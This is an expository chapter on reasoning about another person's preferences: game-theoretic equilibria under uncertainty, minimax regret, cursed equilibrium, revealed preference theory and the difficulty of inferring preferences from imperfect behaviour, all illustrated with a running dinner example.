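The rosé never has the highest expected value, whatever p is. It beats preparing for a only if p is below 2/9, and it beats preparing for c only if p is above 4/7. Ana can also rule it out without assigning probabilities to Ben's choices. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between the other two bottles, she gets 5 on average whether Ben orders a or c, while the rosé gives her only 3 if he orders a and 4 if he orders c.

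The two tests agree because of Pearce's lemma, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) extends to players with private information. By this lemma, an action is a best response to some belief exactly when no random mixture of the available actions beats it in every case. Critics of maximin can therefore point out that if Ana hedges here, no belief about Ben would justify it.

A defender of maximin might reply that the coin's 5 is only an average. Ana could toss the coin, buy the bottle for c and end up with 0, while the rosé always gives her at least 3. Whether this reply works depends on what the numbers measure. If they are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, they already include her attitude to risk, so an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth exactly 5 to her. But if they are dollars and she needs 3 for the bus home, only hedging guarantees that she gets home. If getting home is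 all that matters to her, she should hedge whenever both dishes are possible.

Maximin also makes more sense if Ben can see the bottle before he orders and wants to spoil Ana's evening. Preparing for a then gets her 2, preparing for c gets her 0, and the coin gets her 1 on average, so hedging is best, at 3. If Ben can't see the result of the toss, even a maximin reasoner should prefer the coin, because only the coin guarantees her an average of 5. Ben seems neither hostile nor well informed, so the case for the rosé is weak unless Ana's numbers leave out something about risk.

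Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) found another problem with maximin in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*. Someone who knows that Ana uses it can steer her by telling her the truth. In their simplest example, here with Ana and Ben as the players, Ana goes left or right and Ben then picks one of two outcomes. Going left gives her 0 or 2, and going right gives her 1 or 3. She can't predict what Ben will do, so she compares the worst outcomes, 0 and 1, and goes right. Ben then picks the outcome he prefers, which gives Ana 3 and him 2.

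Now suppose Ben first tells Ana, truthfully, that if she goes left he will pick the outcome that gives her 2. The least she can get on the left rises from 0 to 2, so she goes left. The information raises her guaranteed payoff, but she actually gets 2 instead of 3, while Ben gets 3 instead of 2.

The trick depends on Ana not knowing enough about Ben. If she knew his preferences and trusted him to act on them, she could work out that he would give her 2 on the left and 3 on the right, and she would learn nothing new from his announcement. The trick also fails if the outcome Ben commits to on the left is the one that gives her 0. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that in a game where two players take turns, each choosing between two moves n times, Ben needs at most n announcements to bring about any outcome he can induce this way. With ten moves each, the game has about a million possible endings,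 and ten announcements are enough.

Ana can also make her worst case less extreme by using what she knows about how Ben operates. Asta and Avni (2026), in *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent*, give the example of a warehouse robot that has to avoid another robot. Planning as if the other robot were trying to cause a crash would be far too cautious. The owner may know that the other robot always takes the shortest route to its package, but not which package it is collecting. The worst case then only has to cover the shortest routes to the possible packages.

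Narrowing the possibilities this way can also let a player find out which one is true before committing. In one of Asta and Avni's examples, a player can reach the target by two routes, and each of two types of opponent blocks a different one. Neither route is safe as a first move, but the player can go to a place where the two types would move differently, watch what the opponent does, and then come back and take the open route. In another example, the player has no such opportunity and can win only half the time, by choosing a route at random. Deciding whether a player has a guaranteed win is NP-complete in these games, and it becomes harder (PSPACE-complete) if the opponent may have several routes to the same goal.

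### When Ben is also guessing about Ana

Now suppose that Ben may care about the wine, and that he phones in his order without knowing which bottle Ana has bought. Her best choice depends on what she expects him to order, which depends on what he expects her to buy, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi showed how to analyse such situations in three papers in 1967 and 1968. He listed the types that each player could be and treated the actual types as the result of a lottery held before the game. The odds in this lottery are the *common prior*. Every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

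In our example, Ben is either devoted or flexible. If he is devoted, he wants a with any wine, so a is worth 5 to him and c is worth 1. If he is flexible, he wants a dish that suits the wine. The dish Ana prepared for is then worth 5 to him and the other is worth 1, but with the rosé each is worth 3. Ben knows which type he is. Ana knows only that there is a 1/4 chance that he is devoted, and Ben knows that this is her estimate.

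A strategy lists an action for each type a player could be. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, every type's action has the highest expected utility available to that type, given the prior and the other players' strategies. We can look for one by guessing a strategy for each player and checking whether any player could do better by changing theirs.

Let's guess that Ana prepares for c, devoted Ben orders a, and flexible Ben orders c. Ana gets 3/4 × 8, or 6, on average. If she prepared for a instead, she would get 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2, or 4, and hedging would give her 3.75. She has no reason to change. Neither does Ben, since both of his types get 5, so these choices are an equilibrium.

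There is a second equilibrium, in which Ana prepares for a and both types of Ben order a. Ana gets 10, both types of Ben get 5, and again nobody wants to change. This equilibrium is better for Ana and just as good for Ben, but the definition of equilibrium gives them no reason to expect it over the first. If Ana has the first equilibrium in mind and flexible Ben has the second, she prepares for c, he orders a, and she gets 0.

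The prior determines which equilibria exist. If the chance that Ben is devoted were 1/2, Ana would get 4 by preparing for c and 6 by preparing for a in the first equilibrium. She would therefore switch, and only the second equilibrium would remain. The cut-off is the same 0.375 we found before, because only devoted Ben orders a in the first equilibrium.

The players also have to agree on the prior. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 1/4 chance that Ben is devoted, and she prepares for c. Flexible Ben wrongly believes that they both put the chance at 1/2. He concludes that she is preparing for a, so he orders a. Ana gets 0 even though both of them reasoned correctly from their own numbers.

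#### Where the prior comes from

In *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) had 69 people play 15 rounds of a negotiation game. Players used coloured chips to move towards a goal square worth 100 points. A proposer could offer to trade chips with a responder, who could accept, take a rival offer or reject every offer. From 536 proposals, Ficici and Pfeffer estimated what the proposers wanted and what the proposers thought the responders wanted.

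The responders fell into two types. About 67 percent cared mainly about their own gain, and about 33 percent cared more about keeping the proposer from gaining. In a representative run of the model, one group of proposers acted as if the split were 49 to 51 and another as if it were 97 to 3, which is far from a common prior. However, the evidence that the proposers' beliefs were wrong is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and a model with correct beliefs predicted nearly the same behaviour on average. The clearest result was that proposers didn't assume responders were like themselves. A model with that assumption fitted the data worse than one in which proposers had no beliefs about responders at all.

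Even a good estimate of the prior can go out of date, and an opponent may have reason to make it wrong. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) studies games in which one team searches for a flag and the other team knows where it is. If the searchers plan around a 60 percent chance that the flag is on the right, the defenders can exploit that plan. With three possible locations, the probabilities might change from 60, 10 and 30 percent to 0, 5 and 95 percent, and a strategy designed for the old probabilities could do very badly.

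One response is to let each player have a separate prior. *Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (2025) builds an equilibrium on each player's personal regret, which is the gap between the average payoff of the action taken and the highest average payoff of any action. If Ana thinks a and c are equally likely, preparing for a gives her the highest average payoff available, 6, so her personal regret is 0. If we instead compared her with someone who always brings the right bottle and gets 9 on average, her regret would be 3, but only because she lacked information she couldn't have had. The paper rejects this harsher measure because it gives inconsistent results when one decision is nested inside another. With separate priors, the players don't need to agree on probabilities, but Ana still has to come up with her own.

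### Doing without a prior

Sometimes Ana doesn't need probabilities because one action is *dominant*, meaning that it is best whatever the other agent wants and does. Hyafil and Boutilier point out that dominance depends only on which types are possible, so it doesn't matter if Ana has the odds wrong. If Ben simply orders his favourite dish, she needs only her partial order of his preferences to check whether one action is best for every dish he might choose.

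She can rely on dominance only if she hasn't left out a possible type. It doesn't help her when different types call for different actions, as in the wine problem, where a and c need different bottles. It does help in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If you know what the item is worth to you, you can't do better than to bid exactly that, whatever the other bidders want.

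An *ex post equilibrium* is less demanding. Each player's action only has to remain best, given the other players' strategies, after everyone's type is revealed. In our game, Ana preparing for a and both types of Ben ordering a is an ex post equilibrium, because she would buy the same bottle if she knew his type. The equilibrium in which she prepares for c is not ex post, because she would regret her bottle if she learned that Ben was devoted. An ex post equilibrium is reassuring, but many games have none.

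#### Robust equilibrium

In 2006, Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed a more widely applicable idea, the *robust equilibrium*. Each player knows the range of possible payoffs but has no probabilities for them, and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. Aghassi's thesis, *Robust optimization, game theory, and variational inequalities*, shows that a robust equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, unlike an ex post equilibrium.

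In our game, everyone settling on a is a robust equilibrium, but there are others. In one, Ana tosses a fair coin to choose between the two main bottles, devoted Ben orders a, and flexible Ben orders c. Ana can expect 5 from either type, and no other strategy guarantees her as much. Flexible Ben is content to order c because both dishes have an even chance of suiting the wine. Ana would get twice as much if they both settled on a, so a robust equilibrium can still be a poor one for her.

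Robust equilibrium also doesn't help Ana choose if the worst case is equally bad for every action. Suppose Ben might cancel, which would make every bottle worth 0. All of Ana's actions then have the same worst payoff. She can still choose by minimax regret. If Ben cancels, no bottle would have been better than another, so her regret is 0 whatever she bought. Her largest regrets are still 6, 10 and 7, so she prepares for a.

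#### Minimax-regret equilibrium

Hyafil and Boutilier first proposed an equilibrium based on regret in 2004. In a *minimax-regret equilibrium*, each player minimises their largest regret over the other players' possible types, taking the others' strategies as given. Hyafil and Boutilier proved that every game with finitely many players, actions and types has one, though the players may have to randomise.

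In our game's only minimax-regret equilibrium, Ana prepares for a and both types of Ben order it, which is also the best result for her. If devoted Ben ordered a and flexible Ben ordered c, Ana's best plan would be to prepare for a with probability 5/8 and for c with probability 3/8, giving her an expected regret of 3.75 against either type. But then the wine would be more likely to suit a, so flexible Ben would rather order a too. Once both types order a, Ana has no reason to prepare for c.

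The concept assumes that players know how each type will act, even though they don't know which type they are facing. This is a strong assumption to make about someone they have just met. The concept also ignores how likely each choice is. In the simple problem where Ben doesn't care about the wine, Ana would still choose the bottle for a under minimax regret even if he ordered c nine times in ten, because the regrets in the table would be the same.

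Aggarwal and How address this by keeping only rough information about probabilities. Their rule assumes that rare types stay rare, allows any probabilities consistent with that, and minimises the worst expected regret. If Ana is confident that the chance of a is at most 10 percent, her worst expected regret is 6 if she prepares for a, 1 if she prepares for c and 4.3 if she hedges. She now prepares for c, as common sense suggests. In simulated flag searches, strategies based on this rule had substantially better worst-case results than Bayesian ones. The rule is harder to compute, and it can still fail badly if a type that Ana thought was rare is actually common.

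Hyafil and Boutilier also apply regret to someone who sets the rules for others. A divorcing couple own a painting, and an arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, put it in a museum or burn it. The arbitrator doesn't know how attached either of them is. Having the painting is worth 100 to a spouse who is very attached to it and 2 to one who isn't. Burning it is worth −10 to both. The arbitrator wants to maximise their combined utility, but if claiming to be attached were free, both would do it.

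The rule that minimizes the arbitrator's largest regret has a small chance of burning the painting. If both spouses claim to be unattached, each gets it half the time. If only one claims to be attached, that person gets it about 73 percent of the time, the other gets it about 23 percent of the time, and the arbitrator burns it otherwise. If both claim to be attached, the chance of burning rises to 9 percent. An unattached husband whose wife is also unattached expects 0.5 × 2, or 1, if he is honest. If he lies, he expects about 0.727 × 2 − 0.045 × 10, which is also about 1, so he gains nothing by lying. The arbitrator's largest regret is 27.7, which occurs when exactly one spouse is attached. If the couple can make payments, there is a rule with no regret.

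#### How much missing information costs

These methods are most useful when a mistake about preferences would have serious consequences, which isn't always the case. *Project Submission Games in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) studies people who choose which projects to submit to a public vote on how to spend a budget. The experiment compared proposers who knew every voter's preferences with proposers who had seen only a sample of 1 to 50 percent of the ballots. Under one simple approval rule, the limited information made no difference to the proposers' utility in the vast majority of cases. This is encouraging for anyone dealing with a large group, because a sample of voters can represent the rest. It is less relevant to Ana, because she is dealing only with Ben and has no group to sample.

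### Forgetting what a choice reveals

Ana's payoff from a bottle depends only on what Ben orders, so she only needs to know how likely he is to order each dish. In other situations, her payoff also depends on something that Ben knows, so she also has to consider why he would act as he does. If Ben takes one bite of his dinner and offers to swap plates, the offer is a reason to think that his dish is bad. People often miss such links, a mistake that Eyster and Rabin modelled in 2005 as *cursed equilibrium*. Fully cursed players know the odds of each situation and correctly predict how often others take each action, but they treat others' actions as unrelated to the situation.

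In Cohen and Li's example, conditions are good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. An insider knows which, and takes part only if conditions are good. An outsider doesn't know and has to decide whether to join. The outsider gets 1 from joining if the insider takes part. If the insider stays away, the outsider gets −1 from joining in good conditions and −5 in bad ones.

A careful outsider realises that the insider stays away only when conditions are bad. Joining is therefore worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2, so the careful outsider stays out. A cursed outsider also expects the insider to stay away a quarter of the time, but doesn't connect this with bad conditions. They therefore value joining without the insider at 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (−5) = −2, and joining overall at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4. The cursed outsider joins and loses 1/2 on average.

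Much of the experimental evidence comes from the takeover game, which Samuelson and Bazerman studied in 1985. A buyer makes one offer for a company, and the seller, who knows what it is worth, accepts or refuses. The company is always worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the seller. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the seller. If the seller accepts an offer of 60, the company must be worth less than 60 to the seller, so on average it is worth 30 to the seller and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. The same reasoning applies to any offer. The buyer loses a quarter of the price on average when the seller accepts, so the best offer is 0.

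A cursed buyer thinks the seller's acceptance reveals nothing, and so expects an average company, worth 50 to the seller and 75 to the buyer. An offer of 37.5 then seems best. But the companies sold at that price are worth only about 28 to the buyer on average. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes the same mistake in a used-car market, where a cursed buyer ignores the link between what the seller knows about the car and the price the seller will accept.

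Cursed buyers can offer too little as well as too much. If the company is worth between 100 and 200 to the seller, the best offer is 200, which the seller always accepts and which earns the buyer 25 on average. Cursed buyers offer only 162.5, because they don't realise that a higher offer also attracts better companies. Holt and Sherman tested this in 1994 by changing the range of values between games. A computer played the seller, using a strategy the buyers knew. Cohen and Li report that buyers offered too much with some ranges and too little with others. This is good evidence for cursedness, since a taste for winning would explain only the high offers.

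Cohen and Li's review of the evidence finds that people still make the mistake when stakes are high and they have moderate experience, and that it fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better than students in a laboratory auction. False beliefs about others don't seem to cause the mistake. Nagel and colleagues found evidence against that explanation in a 2025 experiment where participants bid against computers that copied the participants' own past behaviour. Other experiments suggest that people have trouble working out what would have to be true for their offer to succeed.

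Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know how often others take each action, which is implausible for people who have just met. *Cursed Rationalizability* drops this assumption. Its procedure starts with every action and repeatedly removes those that no cursed player would take, given the actions that remain for everyone else. In the insider example, this leaves joining as the outsider's only option, whereas the same procedure leaves only staying out if the players reason carefully. To predict a newcomer's behaviour in such a game, an observer needs to know how the newcomer reasons as well as what the newcomer wants.

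## Inferring preferences from observed choices

So far, Ana has used facts she already had about Ben. She can learn more by watching what he orders. How much she learns from an order depends on what was on the menu, what Ben believed about it and how reliably he picks what he likes best. We assume throughout that his preferences stay the same while she watches.

### What a choice from a known menu reveals

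In the simplest case, Ben has a ranking without ties, knows what is on the menu and always takes his favourite. If he takes a when all four dishes are available, Ana keeps only the three completions with a on top (abcd, acbd and acdb). She learns nothing about how he ranks the dishes he passed over.

To learn about those, she needs to see him choose from a menu without a. If a sells out and he takes c, she can cross out abcd. If c sells out too and he takes b over d, only acbd remains. If each dish he picks is removed before he chooses again, three choices reveal a full ranking of four dishes, and 19 choices reveal a ranking of 20. Ana learns nothing from a choice she could already predict for certain, such as a from a menu of a and b.

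Revealed preference theorists also use choices like these to check whether someone has a consistent ranking. Ana writes down "x over y" whenever Ben takes x and leaves y, and then looks for cycles. Suppose he takes a over b on Monday, b over c on Tuesday and c over a on Wednesday. No ranking fits all three choices in this cycle, although any two of them are consistent. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes a 1966 theorem by Marcel Richter which implies that if Ana's comparisons contain no cycle, at least one ranking explains every choice.

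Sydney Afriat proved a similar theorem in 1967 for shoppers who face prices. If Ben buys one basket when he could have afforded another, he must like the first at least as much. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, he must like the first more, because he could have bought the other and spent the change on something extra. Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1, and Ben spends $10 on four apples and two pears. Two apples and four pears would have cost $8, so he prefers the basket he bought. Later the prices swap, and he spends $10 on two apples and four pears when the first basket would have cost $8. Now he seems to prefer the second basket, so his two choices form a cycle.

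Afriat's theorem states that if a shopper's purchases contain no such cycle, some utility function that always rises with quantity explains all of them. The proof constructs this function by assigning a utility level to each basket Ben bought and a positive value per dollar to each shopping trip. For each trip, we estimate a new basket's utility by starting with the utility of the basket he bought and adding the trip's value per dollar times the extra amount the new basket would have cost at that day's prices. If the new basket would have cost less, we subtract the value of the savings instead. The new basket's utility is the lowest of these estimates. No basket he could have afforded on a trip then has a higher utility than the one he bought, so the function explains every purchase. Suitable levels and values exist exactly when there is no cycle, and linear programming can find them.

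*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) showed how to use purchases to test whether a shopper maximises utility, recover the shopper's preferences and forecast demand, without assuming a particular formula for utility. Ana does something similar with completions.

#### What a cycle means

A cycle shows that at least one of the observer's assumptions is false, but not which one. Ben's preferences may be intransitive or may have changed between choices. He may have chosen the wrong option by mistake, or misread the menu on Wednesday. Ana may also have described the options too coarsely, like an observer who records that the dinner guest declined an apple but not that it was the last one.

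Some apparent preference cycles occur because a person likes the options equally. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, a shopper buys one unit of a good for $3 when another good costs $2, and later, when the prices have swapped, buys one unit of the other good for $3. If he can buy only whole units and has no other use for the dollar he would save by choosing the cheaper good, he may like the two goods equally. The cycle appears because the test assumes that leftover money is always worth something.

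The size of a violation matters too. In 1973, Afriat proposed measuring it by how much money the shopper would have to be wasting. In the fruit example, the contradiction disappears if we allow the shopper to waste 20 percent of the budget. An observer might overlook a waste of 1 percent, but a waste of 20 percent suggests that the assumptions are wrong somewhere.

Choices can fail to fit a single ranking even when no two of them directly conflict. Ben's three choices from Monday to Wednesday contain no direct conflict, so they satisfy what economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that when choices satisfy this axiom but no single utility function explains them, Varian's method may reveal little about the person's preferences. They explain such choices with a separate "local" utility function for each pair of options and derive more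 informative bounds on those preferences. Ana should therefore check for longer cycles before she treats Ben's choices as evidence of one ranking.

### Learning from someone who makes mistakes

If Ben sometimes orders at random, a single slip can create a cycle and leave Ana with no ranking that fits. She can avoid this by assigning probabilities to rankings. In our earlier forecast, Ana gave a 3/4 chance to acbd and a 1/4 chance to cadb, and Ben ordered with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, from his favourite to his least favourite. When Ana sees Ben's choice, she applies Bayes's rule. She multiplies each ranking's probability by the chance that Ben would make that choice if he had that ranking, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

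If he orders c, the probability of acbd falls from 75 to 60 percent, because he had a 4/15 chance of ordering c under acbd and an 8/15 chance under cadb. A second order of c lowers it to 43 percent. If each step down the ranking divided the weight by ten instead of two, the first order alone would lower it to 23 percent. Ana learns faster from someone she believes to be reliable, and if she overestimates his reliability, she will become too confident too soon.

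Even a choice that looks like a mistake can be informative. If Ben orders b, the probability of the ranking acbd rises from 75 to 86 percent, because b is third in that ranking and last in the other. Repeated orders count as separate evidence only if Ben makes a fresh choice each time. If he chose c once and now orders it from habit, Ana may learn little more from a month of lunches than from the first one.

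#### Do people reason this way?

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people's inferences match this kind of calculation. In its model, a bag of candy is worth the sum of its pieces, and people choose between bags by the logit rule. In one example, each kind of candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a 40 percent chance of 2. The table shows how the choice of a bag containing candy X changes the chance that X is worth 2.

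| Chosen bag | Other bags | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 40% |
| X and A | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A; B | 56% |

We can't infer anything about X from the first choice because both bags contain it. In the second, the chooser may have wanted candy A or just more candy. The last choice is the strongest evidence of a preference for X, because the chooser picked X by itself over two alternatives.

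In the first experiment, 85 students each ranked 47 such choices by how strongly they suggested a liking for X. About half the students saw bags of candy, and the others saw sets of electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X. The model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. A simpler rule, which ranks choices only by how likely they would be if the person liked X best, did very badly for candy (−0.51) because it gives the top score to any choice made when only one bag was available.

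The students might instead have used rules of thumb, such as counting the rejected bags. A statistical model with ten such features reached an average correlation of 0.77 for candy on choices it had not been fitted to, against 0.98 for the Bayesian model. For shocks, however, a version designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.88, close to the Bayesian model's 0.90, and a single feature outperformed the Bayesian model for 21 of 39 students. The evidence that people reason backwards from choices is therefore much stronger for candy than for shocks.

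A second experiment, with 160 people, revisited a puzzle from a 1974 study by Darren Newtson. Lee takes a bag with candies X and A, and turns down two bags with two candies each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and turns down two bags with one candy each. Lee gave up more candy, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but he may have wanted A. Newtson found that people credit the person in Rachel's position with the stronger preference, but he could not explain why. The Bayesian model predicts this result, and the new participants made the same judgment. In a third experiment, 30 people treated repeated identical choices as stronger evidence than a single choice. Repetition would add no evidence if they expected others to always choose perfectly, so they seem to allow for mistakes.

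The direction of the evidence can also depend on whether the options are pleasant. If someone accepts two shocks when they could have had one, the extra shock suggests that they find both tolerable, whereas an extra candy makes it less clear which one they wanted. In *Decision factors that support preference learning*, Jern and Kemp tested 320 people's inferences about shocks and found that they differed systematically from inferences about candy.

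The choosers in all these experiments were fictional, so there were no true preferences to check the answers against. The correlations measure how closely people's inferences match a model's. If real shoppers don't choose by anything like the logit rule, both sets of inferences could be wrong.

### When a false belief could explain the choice

A random slip is only one reason why Ben might not order his favourite. Suppose Ana thinks he is equally likely to prefer a to c or c to a. Both dishes are available and he likes them better than anything else, but whichever he prefers, there is a 0.2 chance that he wrongly thinks a has sold out. He makes no other mistakes. Ana then sees him order c.

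| Ben prefers | He thinks a is | Probability before | He orders | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | available | 0.4 | a | 0 |
| a | sold out | 0.1 | c | 1/6 |
| c | available | 0.4 | c | 2/3 |
| c | sold out | 0.1 | c | 1/6 |

Before Ana saw the order, the probability that he would take c was 0.6, including a 0.1 probability that he would take c while preferring a. The probability that he prefers a therefore falls from 1/2 to 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. Under revealed preference, it would be zero. Ana also learns about his beliefs, since the probability that he thinks a has sold out rises from 0.2 to 1/3.

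After Ben orders c once, the probability that he prefers a is q/(1 + q), where q is the chance of the mistake. This is zero if he never makes the mistake, and stays at 1/2 if he always does. The effect of a second order depends on where the mistake comes from. If Ben reads a new menu each day and has an independent 0.2 chance of misreading it each time, a second order of c lowers the probability from 1/6 to 1/26. If he is relying on an old menu saved on his phone, it stays at 1/6 however many times he orders c. Ana would learn more by watching him order after the waiter has told him that both dishes are available. If he still orders c, she can rule out that he prefers a.

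#### Judging whether someone cares

Beliefs matter even more when an observer wants to know how much one person cares about another. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, asked people to judge someone who takes two treats from a box and leaves the rest for a colleague. Their model adds the colleague's enjoyment, weighted by how much the chooser cares, to the chooser's own, and infers that weight from the choice. In the first experiment, 40 participants judged 24 scenes, knowing what the chooser liked and what the chooser believed the colleague liked.

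Suppose the box holds two brownies and two cupcakes, and the chooser prefers brownies. Participants thought it considerate to take one of each and selfish to take both brownies if she didn't know what her colleague liked. They thought the opposite if she knew that her colleague preferred cupcakes. Taking both brownies then leaves each person with their favourite, while taking one of each suggests that she didn't think about her colleague.

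The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the participants' average ratings. The result was similar (0.87) in a second group of 40, who had to work out the tastes from lists of past purchases, and in a third (0.91), where the chooser didn't know which colleague would come next. Simpler models did worse. In the second group, a model based only on what the chooser sacrificed reached 0.58, and one based only on what the colleague received reached 0.01.

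Another 40 people made the reverse inference. They knew how much the chooser cared about her colleague and had to work out what she believed. If a caring person took both burgers, which were her own favourite, and left two veggie wraps, participants inferred that she thought her colleague preferred the wraps. The correlation with the model was again 0.91.

These inferences were possible because participants knew either what the chooser believed or how much she cared. Outside the laboratory, an observer may know neither. *When giving more makes you look worse* points out that earlier experiments also gave participants detailed information about the situation, such as the payoffs of each action. In real life, it is often unclear whether someone acted on purpose or what they would have given up to help.

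### Many explanations fit the same behaviour

In our example, Ana knew that the chance of a mistake was 0.2. Suppose instead that she has to estimate it by watching many diners, each of whom wants either a or c. She finds that 40 percent order a and 60 percent order c. Perhaps 40 percent prefer a and nobody is mistaken. Perhaps half prefer a, and one in five of those wrongly think it has sold out. Or perhaps everyone prefers a, and three in five are mistaken. From the orders, Ana can learn only the share who prefer a multiplied by the share of those who know it is available. Watching another thousand diners would measure that product more precisely without separating its parts. This is an *identification problem*, in which several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

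#### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The problem is worse if the observer makes no assumptions about how people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function scores each action the person could take in each situation by how much they want to take it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

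Suppose Ana knows exactly what Ben would order from every possible menu. For any reward function she can think of, there is a planner that fits, because a planner could ignore what he wants and simply list what he does. At least three odd explanations are therefore always available:

- Ben wants to do exactly what he does, and succeeds every time.
- Ben wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule.
- Ben wants the opposite of what he does, and always picks the worst option.

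Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the three odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any explanation that fits Ben's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a description of what he does. Each of the three odd explanations needs only that description and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest that fit.

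A realistic explanation would have to specify which of Ben's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes a lot of additional information, and they support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about what is rational. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include details like these.

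The case against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both parts of the realistic explanation, it says that Ben's preferences are the opposite of his real ones and that his planner aims for the opposite of those preferences. The two reversals cancel out, so the explanation predicts the same behaviour. Reversing both parts adds very little to the program, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the realistic explanation to the reversed one.

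If Ana only wants to predict Ben's lunch, she doesn't need to know which of these explanations is right, because they all predict the same orders. It matters if she wants to order for him or correct his mistakes, since the dish he always takes may be the one he prefers or a mistake he has made for years. For this situation, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the helper's regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

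#### Assumptions that narrow the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. An observer needs to add some of these *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

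One way to infer preferences from imperfect choices is to allow only a few specific kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs, random noise and a form of temptation called hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version of this discounting, a person divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. An offer of $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to them now, so they would rather have $100 today. But when the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the values are about $3.23 and $3.44, so they plan to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

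Evans and colleagues apply this to people walking to lunch. One person sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. If she is giving in to temptation, she must prefer the café, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. Another person takes a longer route to the café, perhaps because she knows she would give in if she passed the donut shop. She may also have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. The model assigns a probability to each of these explanations.

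When 120 people rated explanations for the two walks, knowing that the walker had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café before, they rated temptation highest. In a second experiment, participants (31 for one walk and 40 for the other) wrote their own explanations without this information. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation lower.

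A third experiment showed 50 people three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59 percent chance that the walker preferred the café, and 54 percent of participants agreed. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so participants could have been evenly split, but the result is far from what we would expect if they had only counted visits. As in the other experiments, the walker was fictional. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority for future work.

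Assumptions about the form of a model can also separate preferences from beliefs. In the negotiation game described earlier, a generous offer could mean that the proposer is kind, or that she expects the responder to refuse anything less. Ficici and Pfeffer proved that in their model, no two settings of the preferences and beliefs lead to the same behaviour across all possible offers. Part of the proof considers offers so attractive that the responder is almost certain to accept. The proposer's beliefs about the responder then hardly matter, so differences in how she values such offers depend only on her preferences. Once an observer has worked out her preferences, other offers reveal her beliefs. The proof assumes that the model describes the proposer correctly, and real negotiations may never include the extreme offers it relies on.

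#### Richer data

A different kind of observation can sometimes let Ana separate diners' preferences from their beliefs when more observations of the same kind would not. Suppose the waiter tells some diners that both dishes are available, and half of them order a. If they have the same tastes as everyone else, half of all diners prefer a. Only 40 percent order it without the announcement, so one in five of those who prefer it must wrongly think it has sold out.

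She could study Ben's decision errors in a similar way, by watching him play a game for cash prizes and assuming that he makes the same kinds of mistakes at lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a promising attempt to learn biases from data, which starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors.

None of this refutes their argument, because the announcement helps only if it doesn't change what diners want, and the cash game helps only if Ben wants to win. If Ben hated money and always picked the worst option, he would play just as well. But assuming that Ben would rather have $10 than nothing is much safer than guessing his whole ranking. In practice, the identification problem seems to be a reason to state the assumptions and choose ones that are easy to defend, rather than to give up on inferring preferences.

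### Choices made to mislead the observer

All of these methods treat Ben's choice as a way to get what he wants from the menu. If he knows Ana is watching, he may also use it to influence what she thinks.

Suppose Ana owns the restaurant. Tomorrow she will offer Ben dish a at a price that depends on what he orders today. If he prefers a to c, tomorrow's dish is worth $8 to him, and otherwise it is worth $3. She thinks the two cases are equally likely. If he prefers a, he can pretend not to by ordering c today, but he will enjoy his lunch less, which is as bad for him as losing $2.

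If Ana believed Ben's order, she would charge $3 after seeing him take c. Ben would then take c even if he preferred a, giving up $2 to save $5. But if he always pretended, she would learn nothing from an order of c. She would charge $8, because an even chance of selling at $8 is better than a certain $3, and he would gain nothing by pretending.

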